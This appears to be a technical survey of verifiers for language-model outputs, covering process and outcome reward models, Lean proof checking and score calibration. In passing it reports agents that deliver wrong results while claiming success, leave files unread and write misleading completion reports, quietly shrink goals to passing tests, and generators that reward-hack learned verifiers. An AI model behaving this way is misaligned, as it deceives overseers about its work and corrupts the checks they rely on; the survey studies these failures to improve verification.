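# Verifier Systems for Language Model Outputs: Process Reward Models, Calibration and Reusable Verdicts

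## Verifiers and the claims they are used to support

A verifier checks a language model's output and returns a score or a verdict. The output may be a short answer, a mathematical proof, a program, or hours of work by an agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a file system or a database. Developers use verifiers to choose among candidate answers, supply rewards during training, and decide whether work may go on to its next step. Verifiers are appealing largely because they can be reused. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how learned evaluators apply human criteria to large numbers of outputs that no person reads, but notes that their scores remain proxies for what people wanted.

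*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) audited 580 failed runs of DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that already reviews its own plans and results as it works. In 405 of those runs, the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no problem. One task in the paper's benchmarks asked for two top-five rankings side by side. A baseline agent merged the two tables without a rule for pairing the rows. The code ran without an error and produced a well-formed table of 25 rows, which paired every row of one ranking with every row of the other. Suppose this table belongs in a report that the system will send only if a second component accepts it.

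The generator is the model or agent whose output needs checking, and the verifier is the component that checks it. A score is a number, often between 0 and 1, that a verifier gives to an output or to one step of it. A verdict is a decision to accept or reject an output, or to abstain. Abstaining is common in practice. *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (2026) covers 30 simulation tasks in which agents called an acceptance review 57 times. The result was a repair request 34 times, a finding of too little evidence 14 times, and permission to submit 9 times.

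A developer can turn scores into verdicts by setting a threshold, but many systems never do, because they only need to rank outputs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) separates ranking, which picks the best of several candidates, from accepting or rejecting each candidate individually against a standard. The usual form of ranking is best-of-N, which samples N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The difference between ranking and accepting or rejecting matters most when every candidate is bad. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used five recorded runs on each of 89 command-line tasks, and on 3 of the tasks all five runs had failed. Even a perfect ranker would return a failed run on those 3 tasks, while a verifier that can reject candidates can reject all five.

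Scores that rank outputs well may also be useless for deciding whether to accept one. On the 36 tasks with a mix of passing and failing runs, Sun and colleagues collected scores from an existing method in which a language model grades recorded runs. Of the 180 scores, 139 lay between 0.45 and 0.55. Such scores can rank five runs, but a score of 0.52 alone does not justify sending the report.

### Kinds of verifier

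| Verifier | What it takes in | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A formal statement and a formal proof | The statement differs from what people meant; the checker has a bug |
| Unit tests | A program, run on chosen inputs | The program fails on inputs that no test covers; a test demands behaviour that nobody specified |
| Trained scoring model | A problem and a solution, whole or step by step | The score tracks something that only usually goes with correctness |
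| Language model as judge | The task, the output and some criteria, as text | Confident wording, length or order sways it; it favours text from its own model |
| Agent that inspects the work | The task, plus files, logs and tools | It looks in the wrong place, misses a requirement, or concludes more than it found |

*AutoPyVerifier* (2026) describes a trade-off seen throughout the table between verifiers built on language models, which can express almost any requirement but make mistakes, and executable checks, which are reliable but cover less. Executable checks can still pass incorrect programs, though. Stroebl and colleagues took programs that had passed the ordinary unit tests of two coding benchmarks and ran them on much larger hidden test suites. Programs written by weaker models failed the hidden tests more often, so passing the ordinary tests was weaker evidence that their programs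 were correct.

Judges that read only text have a different weakness, because the agent being judged often wrote the text. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs, and for every model most of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that judges treat a confident closing message as evidence of completion, and that runs that falsely claim success end with that kind of message.

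Verifiers perform much better when they can inspect the agent's work rather than only its response. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) compared verifiers on 2,586 criteria that people had labelled as met or unmet, across 100 personal-assistant tasks. They measured F1, which combines how many unmet criteria a verifier catches with how often the criteria it flags are in fact unmet. A judge that saw only the agent's response scored no higher than 0.70 with any of eight underlying models. Their own verifier, SAURON, which inspects both the final files and the log of the run, scored 0.96 with the strongest model.

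### The near-exact case: proofs in Lean

Proof checkers are the verifiers most likely to justify an unqualified claim of correctness. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof spells out every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, so software can check all of it. Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians.

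On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written as a Lean library of 17 million lines. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the library, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the exported proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that the proof's final theorem is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

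Software did everything here except the vetting. Lean establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person still has to confirm that it matches what mathematicians mean by the informal one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to read such claims, gives a short Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The definition compiles even though the statement is false. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and with a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 both sides equal 0. Lean would reject any proof of this statement, but if a misstatement happened to be true, Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

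The human part was small for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement was already in a library that experts maintain. It can be much larger. According to Xena, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups in a recent AI-generated proof depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who treated the presence of Lean code as a verdict on the paper would have been wrong in those cases.

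Verifying a theorem also does not verify the proof written for human readers. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean proof behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. An AI system that translates a written argument into Lean can change the argument until the Lean code compiles. The formal theorem is then proved, but the written proof may still contain a mistake that nobody has checked for.

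Checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. It exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). A week-old version of the main independent checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. Since October, Lean has shipped with four additional kernels, one of which has a formal proof of consistency relative to set theory (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). After changes like these, a misread statement looks like a bigger worry than a faulty checker.

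### Counting a verifier's mistakes

Every other kind of verifier makes mistakes often enough to count. Sanayei and colleagues built 637 pairs of agent runs, one run in each pair with a planted fault and the other without it, and measured how often SAURON flagged the fault. It caught 97% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 2% of the clean runs. In whole runs, with rounding, that comes to:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
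|---|---|---|---|
| Clean runs | 624 | 13 | 637 |
| Runs with a planted fault | 19 | 618 | 637 |
| Total | 643 | 631 | 1,274 |

The clean runs count as correct outputs. The true-accept rate is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, here 624 of 637, or 98%. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, 19 of 637, or 3%. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are correct, which is 50% because the experimenters built the set in pairs. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, 624 of 643, or 97%.

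Precision matters to anyone about to rely on an accepted output, and it depends on the generator as well as the verifier. If the verifier's two error rates stayed the same but the generator were wrong nine times in ten, precision would be lower.

### Checking the result and checking the steps

A verifier can check a generator's final output or the steps that produced it. For written reasoning, developers train outcome reward models (ORMs) to score a complete solution and process reward models (PRMs) to score each step. Requirements for agents can also concern either the result or the steps. Sanayei and colleagues describe a task in which an assistant must track a user's February spending and update a savings report. A verifier can check that "The stored house-fund goal is $20,000" by reading the final file, but it can check that "The agent consulted the Chase account before reporting the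 total" only in the log. Some requirements need both sources. For example, the saved report gave an Amazon total of $1,147, while the account data that the agent had retrieved gave $1,832.48.

A check of the steps and a check of the result can disagree and both be correct. A solution may reach the right answer through a bad step, and a log full of sensible actions may end in a broken file. Sun and colleagues account for this in their scoring rules. Within a candidate's argument, each claim is only as strong as the weakest claim it depends on. This rule does not apply to the delivered result, which their system judges against requirements drawn from the task, so a broken step removes one line of support for the result without refuting it. Which check to run depends on what someone will reuse. Someone who needs only the savings report can accept a clumsy route to it, but an auditor, or a developer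 who wants to train on the run, also needs the steps to be sound.

### What makes a verifier separate

In ReAct, a common agent design, one model alternates between reasoning and acting, and also judges whether its own result is good enough. Afoud and Wu (2026) argue in *VReAct* that such a loop has no way to decline. Their conditions for real verification include that the verdict comes from a component distinct from the one that produced the output, and that a controller enforces it so the generator cannot ignore a rejection. The distinct component may be a short program, another model, or the same model in a separate call with restricted inputs.

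Much of the benefit probably comes from restricting the inputs. In the system of Sun and colleagues, the component that writes the acceptance requirements sees the task and some facts about the starting state, but not the candidate's own account. Otherwise an agent could quietly shrink its goal to "the provided tests pass". *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) goes further for financial and legal analyses. A second worker receives the evidence and a description of the required outputs, and must derive the conclusions again without seeing the original ones. Comparing the two versions exposed a defect in the task or its reference analysis for 5.9% of finance candidates and 16.2% of law candidates. Because the two analyses can agree without being right, a third worker reopens the evidence to look for premises that both share.

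Evidence is mixed on whether a fresh context alone, in which the same model has no memory of having written the work, improves verification. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a fresh-context verifier did better than the builder's own tests on 11 of 46 planted software faults, did worse on 1 and tied on the other 34. Using a model from another provider added no detections. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), however, reanalyses an earlier experiment on review and finds F1 scores of 28.6% with a fresh session and 27.1% without, a difference well within chance. These results are compatible if the gain comes mostly from what the verifier looks at and what its task is. *VeriHarness* (2026) similarly explains that a model can usefully check output from the same kind of model because the verifier has different information and a narrower objective. These differences do not make the verifier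 independent of the author, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a reviewer in a separate role may still share the author's training biases or repeat its assumptions.

### Three claims that a passed check might support

If the verifier accepts the report with the two rankings, someone might conclude that this report is correct, that reports that pass are correct at some stated rate, or that the whole reporting pipeline is reliable. People easily confuse these conclusions, but each needs different evidence.

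Calling one output correct means only that it meets the requirement the verifier tested. Afoud and Wu state that their checks decide conditions on one artifact from one run and do not establish that those conditions hold for all runs. *From Question-First to Analyst-First* (Singh and Sharma, 2026) describes a business-reporting system in which a program reruns the database query behind every published figure and suppresses any figure that differs by more than 1%. The paper claims that a published number matches its query, but explicitly does not claim that the number measures what the business meant. If the query contained the faulty merge of the two rankings, the rerun would reproduce the fault and the figure would pass.

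A claim about the share of accepted outputs that are correct is statistical. It needs a sample of outputs whose correctness people have established independently of the verifier, and it holds for outputs like those in the sample, from a similar generator with a similar base rate. The 97% precision in the table above was measured on a set of personal-assistant runs, half of which contained planted faults. It would be a poor estimate for financial reports, and even where it applied, it would not identify which accepted outputs were wrong.

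Besides the verdict, the pipeline's reliability depends on whether anyone wrote down the right requirement, which steps nobody checks, and what happens after a rejection. The most direct evidence of reliability is an end-to-end count of failures, which Yan and colleagues made for RADAR, their system for checking an agent's operations against the data while the analysis runs. RADAR blocks the merge that produced the 25 rows. Over 1,054 tasks, wrong results with no warning fell from 405 with DS-STAR to 289 with RADAR, and runs that delivered nothing fell from 84 to 24. Still, 28.1% of the results RADAR delivered were wrong with no warning. The largest share of those errors came from choosing the wrong data or scope, and RADAR leaves the interpretation of the task to the language model.

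## How outcome and process reward models are trained

Outcome and process reward models are language models trained to output a score. They learn from labelled examples through supervised learning, so what a score means depends mostly on what the labels recorded. A label may record that a final answer was right, that a person found a step valid, or that some model tended to succeed when continuing from a given step. Papers use "process reward model" for models trained on more than one of these kinds of label, which causes a lot of confusion.

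### From answer labels to step labels

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) set the pattern for ORMs. They collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and finetuned a generator on the written solutions. They stopped after two passes through the data because longer training made the generator's samples too similar. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. They labeled each solution 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and trained a separate model to predict that label. At test time, the system used best-of-N with N = 100 on each new problem.

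With a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size, this did slightly better than a finetuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. However, accuracy rose only until there were about 400 candidates and then fell, probably because a large enough search finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. A large generator with a small verifier also beat a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues therefore suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics instead of checking the work thoroughly.

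Answer labels are flawed because a solution with bad reasoning and a right answer gets a 1. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how much this matters on GSM8K. They trained an ORM on answer labels and a PRM on human step labels. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and a generated solution, and marked the first major mistake. A major mistake was a step that stated something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Steps before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later steps counted as incorrect. The cleaned data contained 1,560 solutions and 9,856 step labels.

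The table gives error rates when the system chose among 96 sampled solutions. Majority voting picks the most common answer, while the ORM and PRM versions weight each vote by the solution's score. People judged reasoning errors only in solutions whose final answer was correct.

| Selection method | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
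| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The difference between the ORM and the PRM is too small to mean much. Depending on whether one rater or both had to see a mistake, the last column ranges from 0.6% to 8.3% for the ORM and from 0.5% to 6.5% for the PRM. The ORM's strong performance on reasoning is more surprising. Although it was trained only on final-answer labels, its step-by-step predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They also warn that the result may be specific to maths problems, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

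Step labels made a clearer difference on harder problems. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presents work by Lightman and colleagues on MATH, a benchmark of competition-style problems. People labelled 800,000 steps of model-written solutions as good, neutral or bad, and the team released these labels as PRM800K. With the resulting PRM, the system solved 78% of a representative subset of the MATH test problems, more than with outcome supervision. The team also found that using active learning to choose which solutions to label made labelling more efficient.

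Even these labels contain mistakes. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, point out that annotators only had to agree with reference labels more than 75% of the time to qualify for the final dataset.

### Training a PRM, step by step

A developer first has to cut solutions into steps. Uesato and colleagues had their models write one step per line, then cut at the line breaks. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also describes a method that places the cuts according to the model's confidence. Each step then yields one training example: a prefix (the problem and the steps so far) and a label for the prefix's last step.

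Steps that follow a mistake are hard to label. If a solution computes 7 × 8 = 54 and then adds 10 to get 64, the addition is right but the total is wrong. Uesato and colleagues called all such steps incorrect. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the task as locating the first wrong step and leaves out the later ones, because it is unclear what correctness means after an error.

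The model outputs a score r between 0 and 1 for each step. If y is the step's label, training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, summed over steps:

L = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

A correct step (y = 1) has a loss of 0.05 if the model scores it 0.95, and 0.92 if the model scores it 0.40. An incorrect step (y = 0) scored 0.97 has a loss of 3.51, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

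The loss also determines what the score estimates. Suppose the model gives the same score r to a group of prefixes because it cannot distinguish them, and a fraction q of them have the label 1. The average cross-entropy loss over the group is −q log r − (1 − q) log(1 − r), which is smallest at r = q. A PRM trained only on zeros and ones therefore learns the probability that the label is 1, whatever the label records, at least for data like its training data. The squared error that Cobbe and colleagues used is also smallest at r = q, and they found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

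Developers can read the score from the model in several ways. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one vocabulary token for the verifier, then scaled and shifted the number the model assigned to it (its logit) with two learned parameters. Their verifier gave a score after every token of the solution, which eventually worked better than giving a single score at the end. Gadetsky and colleagues inserted a special marker after each step and passed the model's internal state at the marker through a small two-layer network to get the score.

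It is also possible to do without a new output layer. The model predicts one of two label tokens, such as "yes" and "no", and the score compares their logits a and b:

r = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

With logits of 2 and −1, r is 0.95. The PRM in *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) similarly uses the probability of a token that stands for "no error" as its step score.

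### Labels from rollouts

Human step labels are expensive, especially for problems that need expert annotators. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) derived step labels using only problems with known answers. They cut a solution off after some step and have a language model, called the completer, continue from that prefix to a final answer N times. Each continuation is a rollout. If K of the N rollouts reach the reference answer, K/N is a Monte Carlo estimate of the completer's success probability from that prefix.

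K/N can serve directly as a soft label, and the PRM in *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) is trained on such fractions with the same cross-entropy loss. Wang and colleagues also defined soft labels, but trained on hard ones because two label tokens fit a standard language-model pipeline. Their hard label is 1 if at least one of eight rollouts succeeds. This generous rule often gives a weak prefix the same label as one from which the completer never fails. If the completer has only a 10% chance of succeeding from a prefix, at least one of eight rollouts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%.

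The resulting PRM still ranked solutions well. Choosing among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter generator, it selected a correct answer for 44.5% of the problems in MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting. On GSM8K the PRM's lead over the ORM was smaller, 93.2% against 91.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that GSM8K problems need so few steps that an ORM handles them well, which would also explain why Uesato's group and Lightman's reached different conclusions about step labels.

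The main drawback is the amount of compute required. Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions. If those averaged five steps each, eight rollouts per step would total about 17.6 million. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how OmegaPRM reduces this number by using binary search to find the first error. OmegaPRM tests a prefix that ends midway through the solution. If some rollouts from that prefix succeed, it searches the second half, and otherwise the first. A 16-step solution then needs about four tested prefixes instead of sixteen. The search relies on success being possible before the first error and impossible after it, which is often false.

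OmegaPRM nevertheless produced a useful verifier. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reports that voting weighted by the verifier's scores raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini Pro on MATH500 from 51% to 69.4%.

### Two meanings of a step label

A human label records whether a step is valid, while K/N measures how often one model succeeds when it continues from that step. In maths the two usually agree, but a valid step can have a low K/N and an invalid step can have a high one.

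Uesato and colleagues give an example of a wrong step that leads to a right answer. Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the problem asks how many masks he uses every two days. The generated solution correctly finds that he uses 6 masks a day. The next step multiplies 6 by 2 because "there are 2 days in a day" and gets 12, which is the right answer. A careful annotator would mark that step as wrong. Rollouts from that step only have to copy the 12, so K/N would probably be 8/8.

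A capable completer can also repair mistakes. Suppose a step gives 17 × 6 as 92, and six of eight rollouts redo the multiplication, get 102 and finish correctly. The step's soft label is 0.75 and its hard label is 1, although the step is false. Conversely, a valid first step on a hard problem gets a label of 0 if the completer cannot finish it.

K/N therefore depends on both the prefix and the completer. *Math-Shepherd* used LLemma-7B as the completer and trained reward models with 34 and 70 billion parameters on the resulting labels. Taken literally, a score from one of these reward models is the chance that LLemma-7B would get the right answer at least once in eight tries. That may differ greatly from another generator's success probability, and a generator weaker than the completer will succeed less often than the score suggests.

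This kind of PRM is more like Uesato's ORM than Uesato's PRM, because that ORM also learned to predict, after every step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. The ORM learned from the outcome of the solution itself, whereas *Math-Shepherd* samples eight new endings. Gadetsky and colleagues note in a footnote that the literature uses "PRM" both for models that predict the final outcome and for models that judge whether each step is correct. They use the second sense.

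*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, reports that PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels did worse than those trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. The team attributes this to noisy labels and errors marked at the wrong step, partly because the completer can reach correct answers through incorrect steps. They then kept only the solutions where the judge and the Monte Carlo estimate agreed on the error's location, which were about 40% of the 860,000 samples. The PRM trained on these found errors much better than one trained on the full Monte Carlo data, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

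However, the three PRMs performed almost equally in best-of-N. This makes sense because best-of-N only tests whether the chosen solution has the right final answer, and Monte Carlo labels are based on final answers. A developer who evaluates a PRM only by best-of-N could easily miss that it accepts invalid steps.

The difference shows up on ProcessBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can identify the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, list two PRMs built on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The one trained with *Math-Shepherd* labels averages 28.9, and the one trained with PRM800K labels averages 56.5. Their scores are close on the GSM8K problems,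 at 62.5 and 68.2, but far apart on the much harder Omni-MATH problems, at 7.7 and 44.3. The two datasets contain different solutions as well as different kinds of label, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

Removing noise from Monte Carlo labels helps only to a limited extent. *SCAN* (2025) introduces a method that tries to do this automatically. When Fan and colleagues used it to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as a PRM, the model scored 61.7. The same model scored 63.8 with no PRM training when they just prompted it to judge the steps.

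### From step scores to a solution score

To rank whole solutions, a system has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. For example, a four-step solution might have the scores 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.97.

| Rule | Solution score | When the rule makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.36 | Each score is the chance that a step is valid, given that the earlier steps are |
| Minimum | 0.40 | One bad step spoils a solution, and length should not count against it |
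| Last score | 0.97 | Each score is the chance that the solution will end in the right answer |

The rule for combining step scores should depend on what the labels measure. If each score is the probability that a step is valid given that all earlier steps are valid, the product of the scores is the probability that every step is valid. The PRM in *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* uses the product, while Wang and colleagues use the minimum.

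Multiplying the four scores makes little sense if they are success probabilities, because they all estimate the probability of the same event at different points in the solution, and the last estimate uses the most information. A rise from 0.40 to 0.97 could mean that the generator got past a difficult step. The same rise would be impossible for an accurate PRM trained on Uesato's human labels, because those labels record whether all the steps so far are correct, and that can't become true again after a wrong step.

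The choice of rule can change which solution ranks higher. A second solution with four scores of 0.90 has a product of 0.66 and a minimum of 0.90, both higher than the first solution's, but its last score of 0.90 is lower than the first solution's 0.97. The product also tends to fall as solutions get longer. Five steps at 0.98 each give 0.90, but twenty give 0.67. This drop may reflect a real difference in the chance of an error, or it may only result from the PRM scoring every step slightly below 1.

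*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) compared product scores with correctness on three sets of problems. The scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH500, but many correct solutions got low scores on DAPO-MATH-17k, a harder set. A threshold chosen on easy problems would therefore reject many correct solutions to hard ones.

### Step labels without human annotators

Several methods from 2026 produce step labels without human annotators or rollouts. One of them, uPRM (Gadetsky and colleagues), also works without known final answers. It uses the probabilities an ordinary language model assigns to labels for each step. To test the hypothesis that step 3 is the first error, uPRM places a plus sign after steps 1 and 2 of the solution and a minus sign after step 3, then adds up the log-probabilities the model gives to those three signs. The higher the sum, the more plausible the hypothesis.

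One method scores a batch of solutions in one text, so that the model can use earlier solutions and their marks as examples when it reaches later ones. Reinforcement learning then trains a PRM to propose error positions that give the whole batch a high score. This joint score can become very high when every solution has its error at the same position, so the method needs a correction.

uPRM located first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same base model did when it judged solutions one at a time. It was also about as good as supervised PRMs at choosing among eight solutions. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, against 4.25 hours for a supervised PRM on the same data. Since all the supervision comes from the base model, errors that it consistently fails to see will probably stay invisible to the PRM.

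Fan and colleagues use only final answers as supervision. In their method, TIPS, a model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step and then predicts whether the solution is correct. The reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The step labels don't affect the reward directly, but they still improve because a model that finds the bad step is more likely to predict the outcome correctly, and training reinforces the whole response. With 3,200 labelled solutions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. It scored higher than every trained PRM in the comparison and higher than GPT-5.4-Instruct used as a judge (79.4), but lower than OpenAI's older reasoning model o1-mini (87.9).

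The paper also gives a condition for when this should work. Let D be whether the solution is correct, Y the true step labels, R what the model has worked out before it starts writing, Z its written reasoning, and e its error rate on D. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − h(e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information that the written reasoning contains about the step labels. The right side has three terms: H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome before the reasoning begins, h(e) is the uncertainty that corresponds to the error rate, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when the true step labels are known. If these are 1 bit, 0.47 bits (an error rate of 10%) and 0.1 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. This lower bound falls to zero if the model can guess the outcome before reasoning, or if valid steps often end in failure.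 Even a large value only means that the information is somewhere in the reasoning, so the printed step labels can still be wrong.

Agent tasks fit the condition less well, because the success of a run depends less directly on whether each action was sensible, and the gains on them were smaller. On a benchmark of agent runs, the same 4-billion-parameter model improved from 43.7% to 49.1% at finding the first bad action. A larger model gained 4.5 points on average but lost 3.2 points on one of the four task sets.

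Exact labels are available in domains where software can work out the consequences of a step. Pisano and Navigli use planning puzzles such as stacking blocks or moving passengers by ferry, written in a formal language called PDDL. A program generates possible actions in each situation, and a planner that always finds the shortest plan is used to grade them on five levels:

| Action | Label |
|---|---|
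| Cannot be carried out | 0 |
| Leads to a dead end | 0.25 |
| Forces the plan to return to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Works, but is not part of any shortest plan | 0.75 |
| Is part of a shortest plan | 1 |

This produced about 985,000 labelled steps from 14,714 problems in 11 domains, and adding them to PRM800K or to the *Math-Shepherd* data improved PRMs on mathematical and other reasoning. The scale combines the two meanings of a step label, validity and chance of success. A legal action that leads to a dead end gets 0.25, whereas a human checking for validity would have given it full marks. A PRM trained on this scale therefore learns a grade, and its score of 0.75 should not be read as a 75% probability.

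FoVer, a related method, takes its labels from Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, and from the proof assistant Isabelle. *VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026) describes FoVer's main finding as that PRMs trained on formal logic and proofs also became better at checking ordinary maths and reasoning in natural language. The labels are accurate, but the trained PRM is still making a prediction whenever it scores a step that neither tool can check. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes that each operation in a program declare the types of its inputs and outputs, so that software can check every step directly. These checks don't require a trained model, but they only work for steps that come with such a declaration.

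### Steering a search with step scores

A PRM can score an unfinished solution, so it can guide the generator while the solution is still being written. In beam search, the system keeps a small number of partial solutions, say four. The generator proposes four next steps for each, and the PRM scores the sixteen results. The system keeps the four with the highest scores and repeats the process until the solutions are complete. This is meant to reduce the computing used on solutions that went wrong early.

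Uesato and colleagues used the simplest version, with a single prefix, to produce training data. At each of up to 15 steps, the generator proposed 96 candidates and the system kept the one with the highest PRM score. At test time, choosing step by step was slightly worse than scoring finished solutions, raising the final-answer error by one to two percentage points. A step-by-step search cannot recover a good prefix that it has discarded, and every additional comparison is another chance to pick a step that the PRM scores too highly.

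Success probability is more useful than step validity for guiding search. A generator that always picks the step most likely to be valid can restate the problem or write down true but useless equations. Choosing the step with the highest success probability favors progress, but it can also favor an invalid step that happens to lead to the right answer. Someone who intends to reuse the reasoning would therefore still want to check the finished solution for validity.

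### Why DeepSeek-R1's developers set PRMs aside

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing R1, a model released in January 2025 that was trained to reason at length before it answers, but decided against using them as a training reward. For R1's reasoning training, it relied mainly on rules that check the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to determine whether an intermediate step was correct, since automatic labels were not good enough and human labeling does not scale. It also expected a learned reward to lead to reward hacking, where the generator learns to raise its score without doing better work, and retraining the PRM to keep up would have taken more computing. It still thought PRMs were useful for ranking answers and guiding search.

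Answer checks can fail to provide a useful training signal on hard problems. R1's training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of solutions to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every solution fails, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the reward. When each solution has a 5% chance of being correct, all the solutions in a group of eight fail 66% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues found that, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every sampled solution failed on 45.6% of MATH problems and 82.9% of DAPO-MATH problems. After one pass of training, the figures were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

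VeriGate, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, uses a PRM only when every solution in a group for the same problem is wrong. It credits each step with the sum of the PRM scores from that step onward, relative to the group's average. The generator therefore gains nothing from a trick that raises all the sums for a problem by the same amount. If some solutions are right and others wrong, the answer check alone determines the reward. Agrawal and colleagues report that average accuracy improved by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, with less reward hacking than when a PRM score replaces the answer check.

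Gadetsky and colleagues had some success using a PRM, uPRM, as a reward in its own right. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against uPRM gave an accuracy 4% higher than training it against checked answers. In the same experiments, a PRM trained on human labels led to rapid reward hacking. Reward hacking also occurred with uPRM, but it was rarer and milder.

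## Calibrating process reward scores

To choose the best of several solutions, a PRM only has to rank them correctly. Suppose three partial solutions have success probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, and a PRM scores them 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. All three scores are much too high, but best-of-N and beam search would make the same choices with these scores as with the true probabilities.

Other uses depend on the scores' actual values. A system that stops once a solution has a 90% chance of success would stop at the solution scored 0.95, although its real chance is 30%. A system that abstains when the chance is below 25% should give up on two of the three solutions, but would keep them all. A system that uses the scores to set the number of samples per problem can also go wrong when they are inaccurate. These uses need calibrated scores. For example, about 80% of continuations from prefixes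 scored 0.8 should succeed.

PRMs that rank solutions well aren't always well calibrated, and vice versa. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) tested three PRMs. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B ranked solutions well but badly overestimated their chances of being correct. ReasonEval-7B was better calibrated to begin with but selected solutions poorly. When it chose among 64 solutions from R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, accuracy on MATH500 was 63%, compared with 76% for a single attempt.

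### Brier score and expected calibration error

Let rᵢ be the score for prefix i, and yᵢ what happened: either 0 or 1 for a single outcome, or the fraction of rollouts that succeeded. The Brier score is the mean squared difference over n prefixes:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (rᵢ − yᵢ)²

Expected calibration error (ECE) first sorts the predictions into bins, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. Within each bin b it compares the average score with the average outcome, then weights the gap by the number of predictions n_b in the bin:

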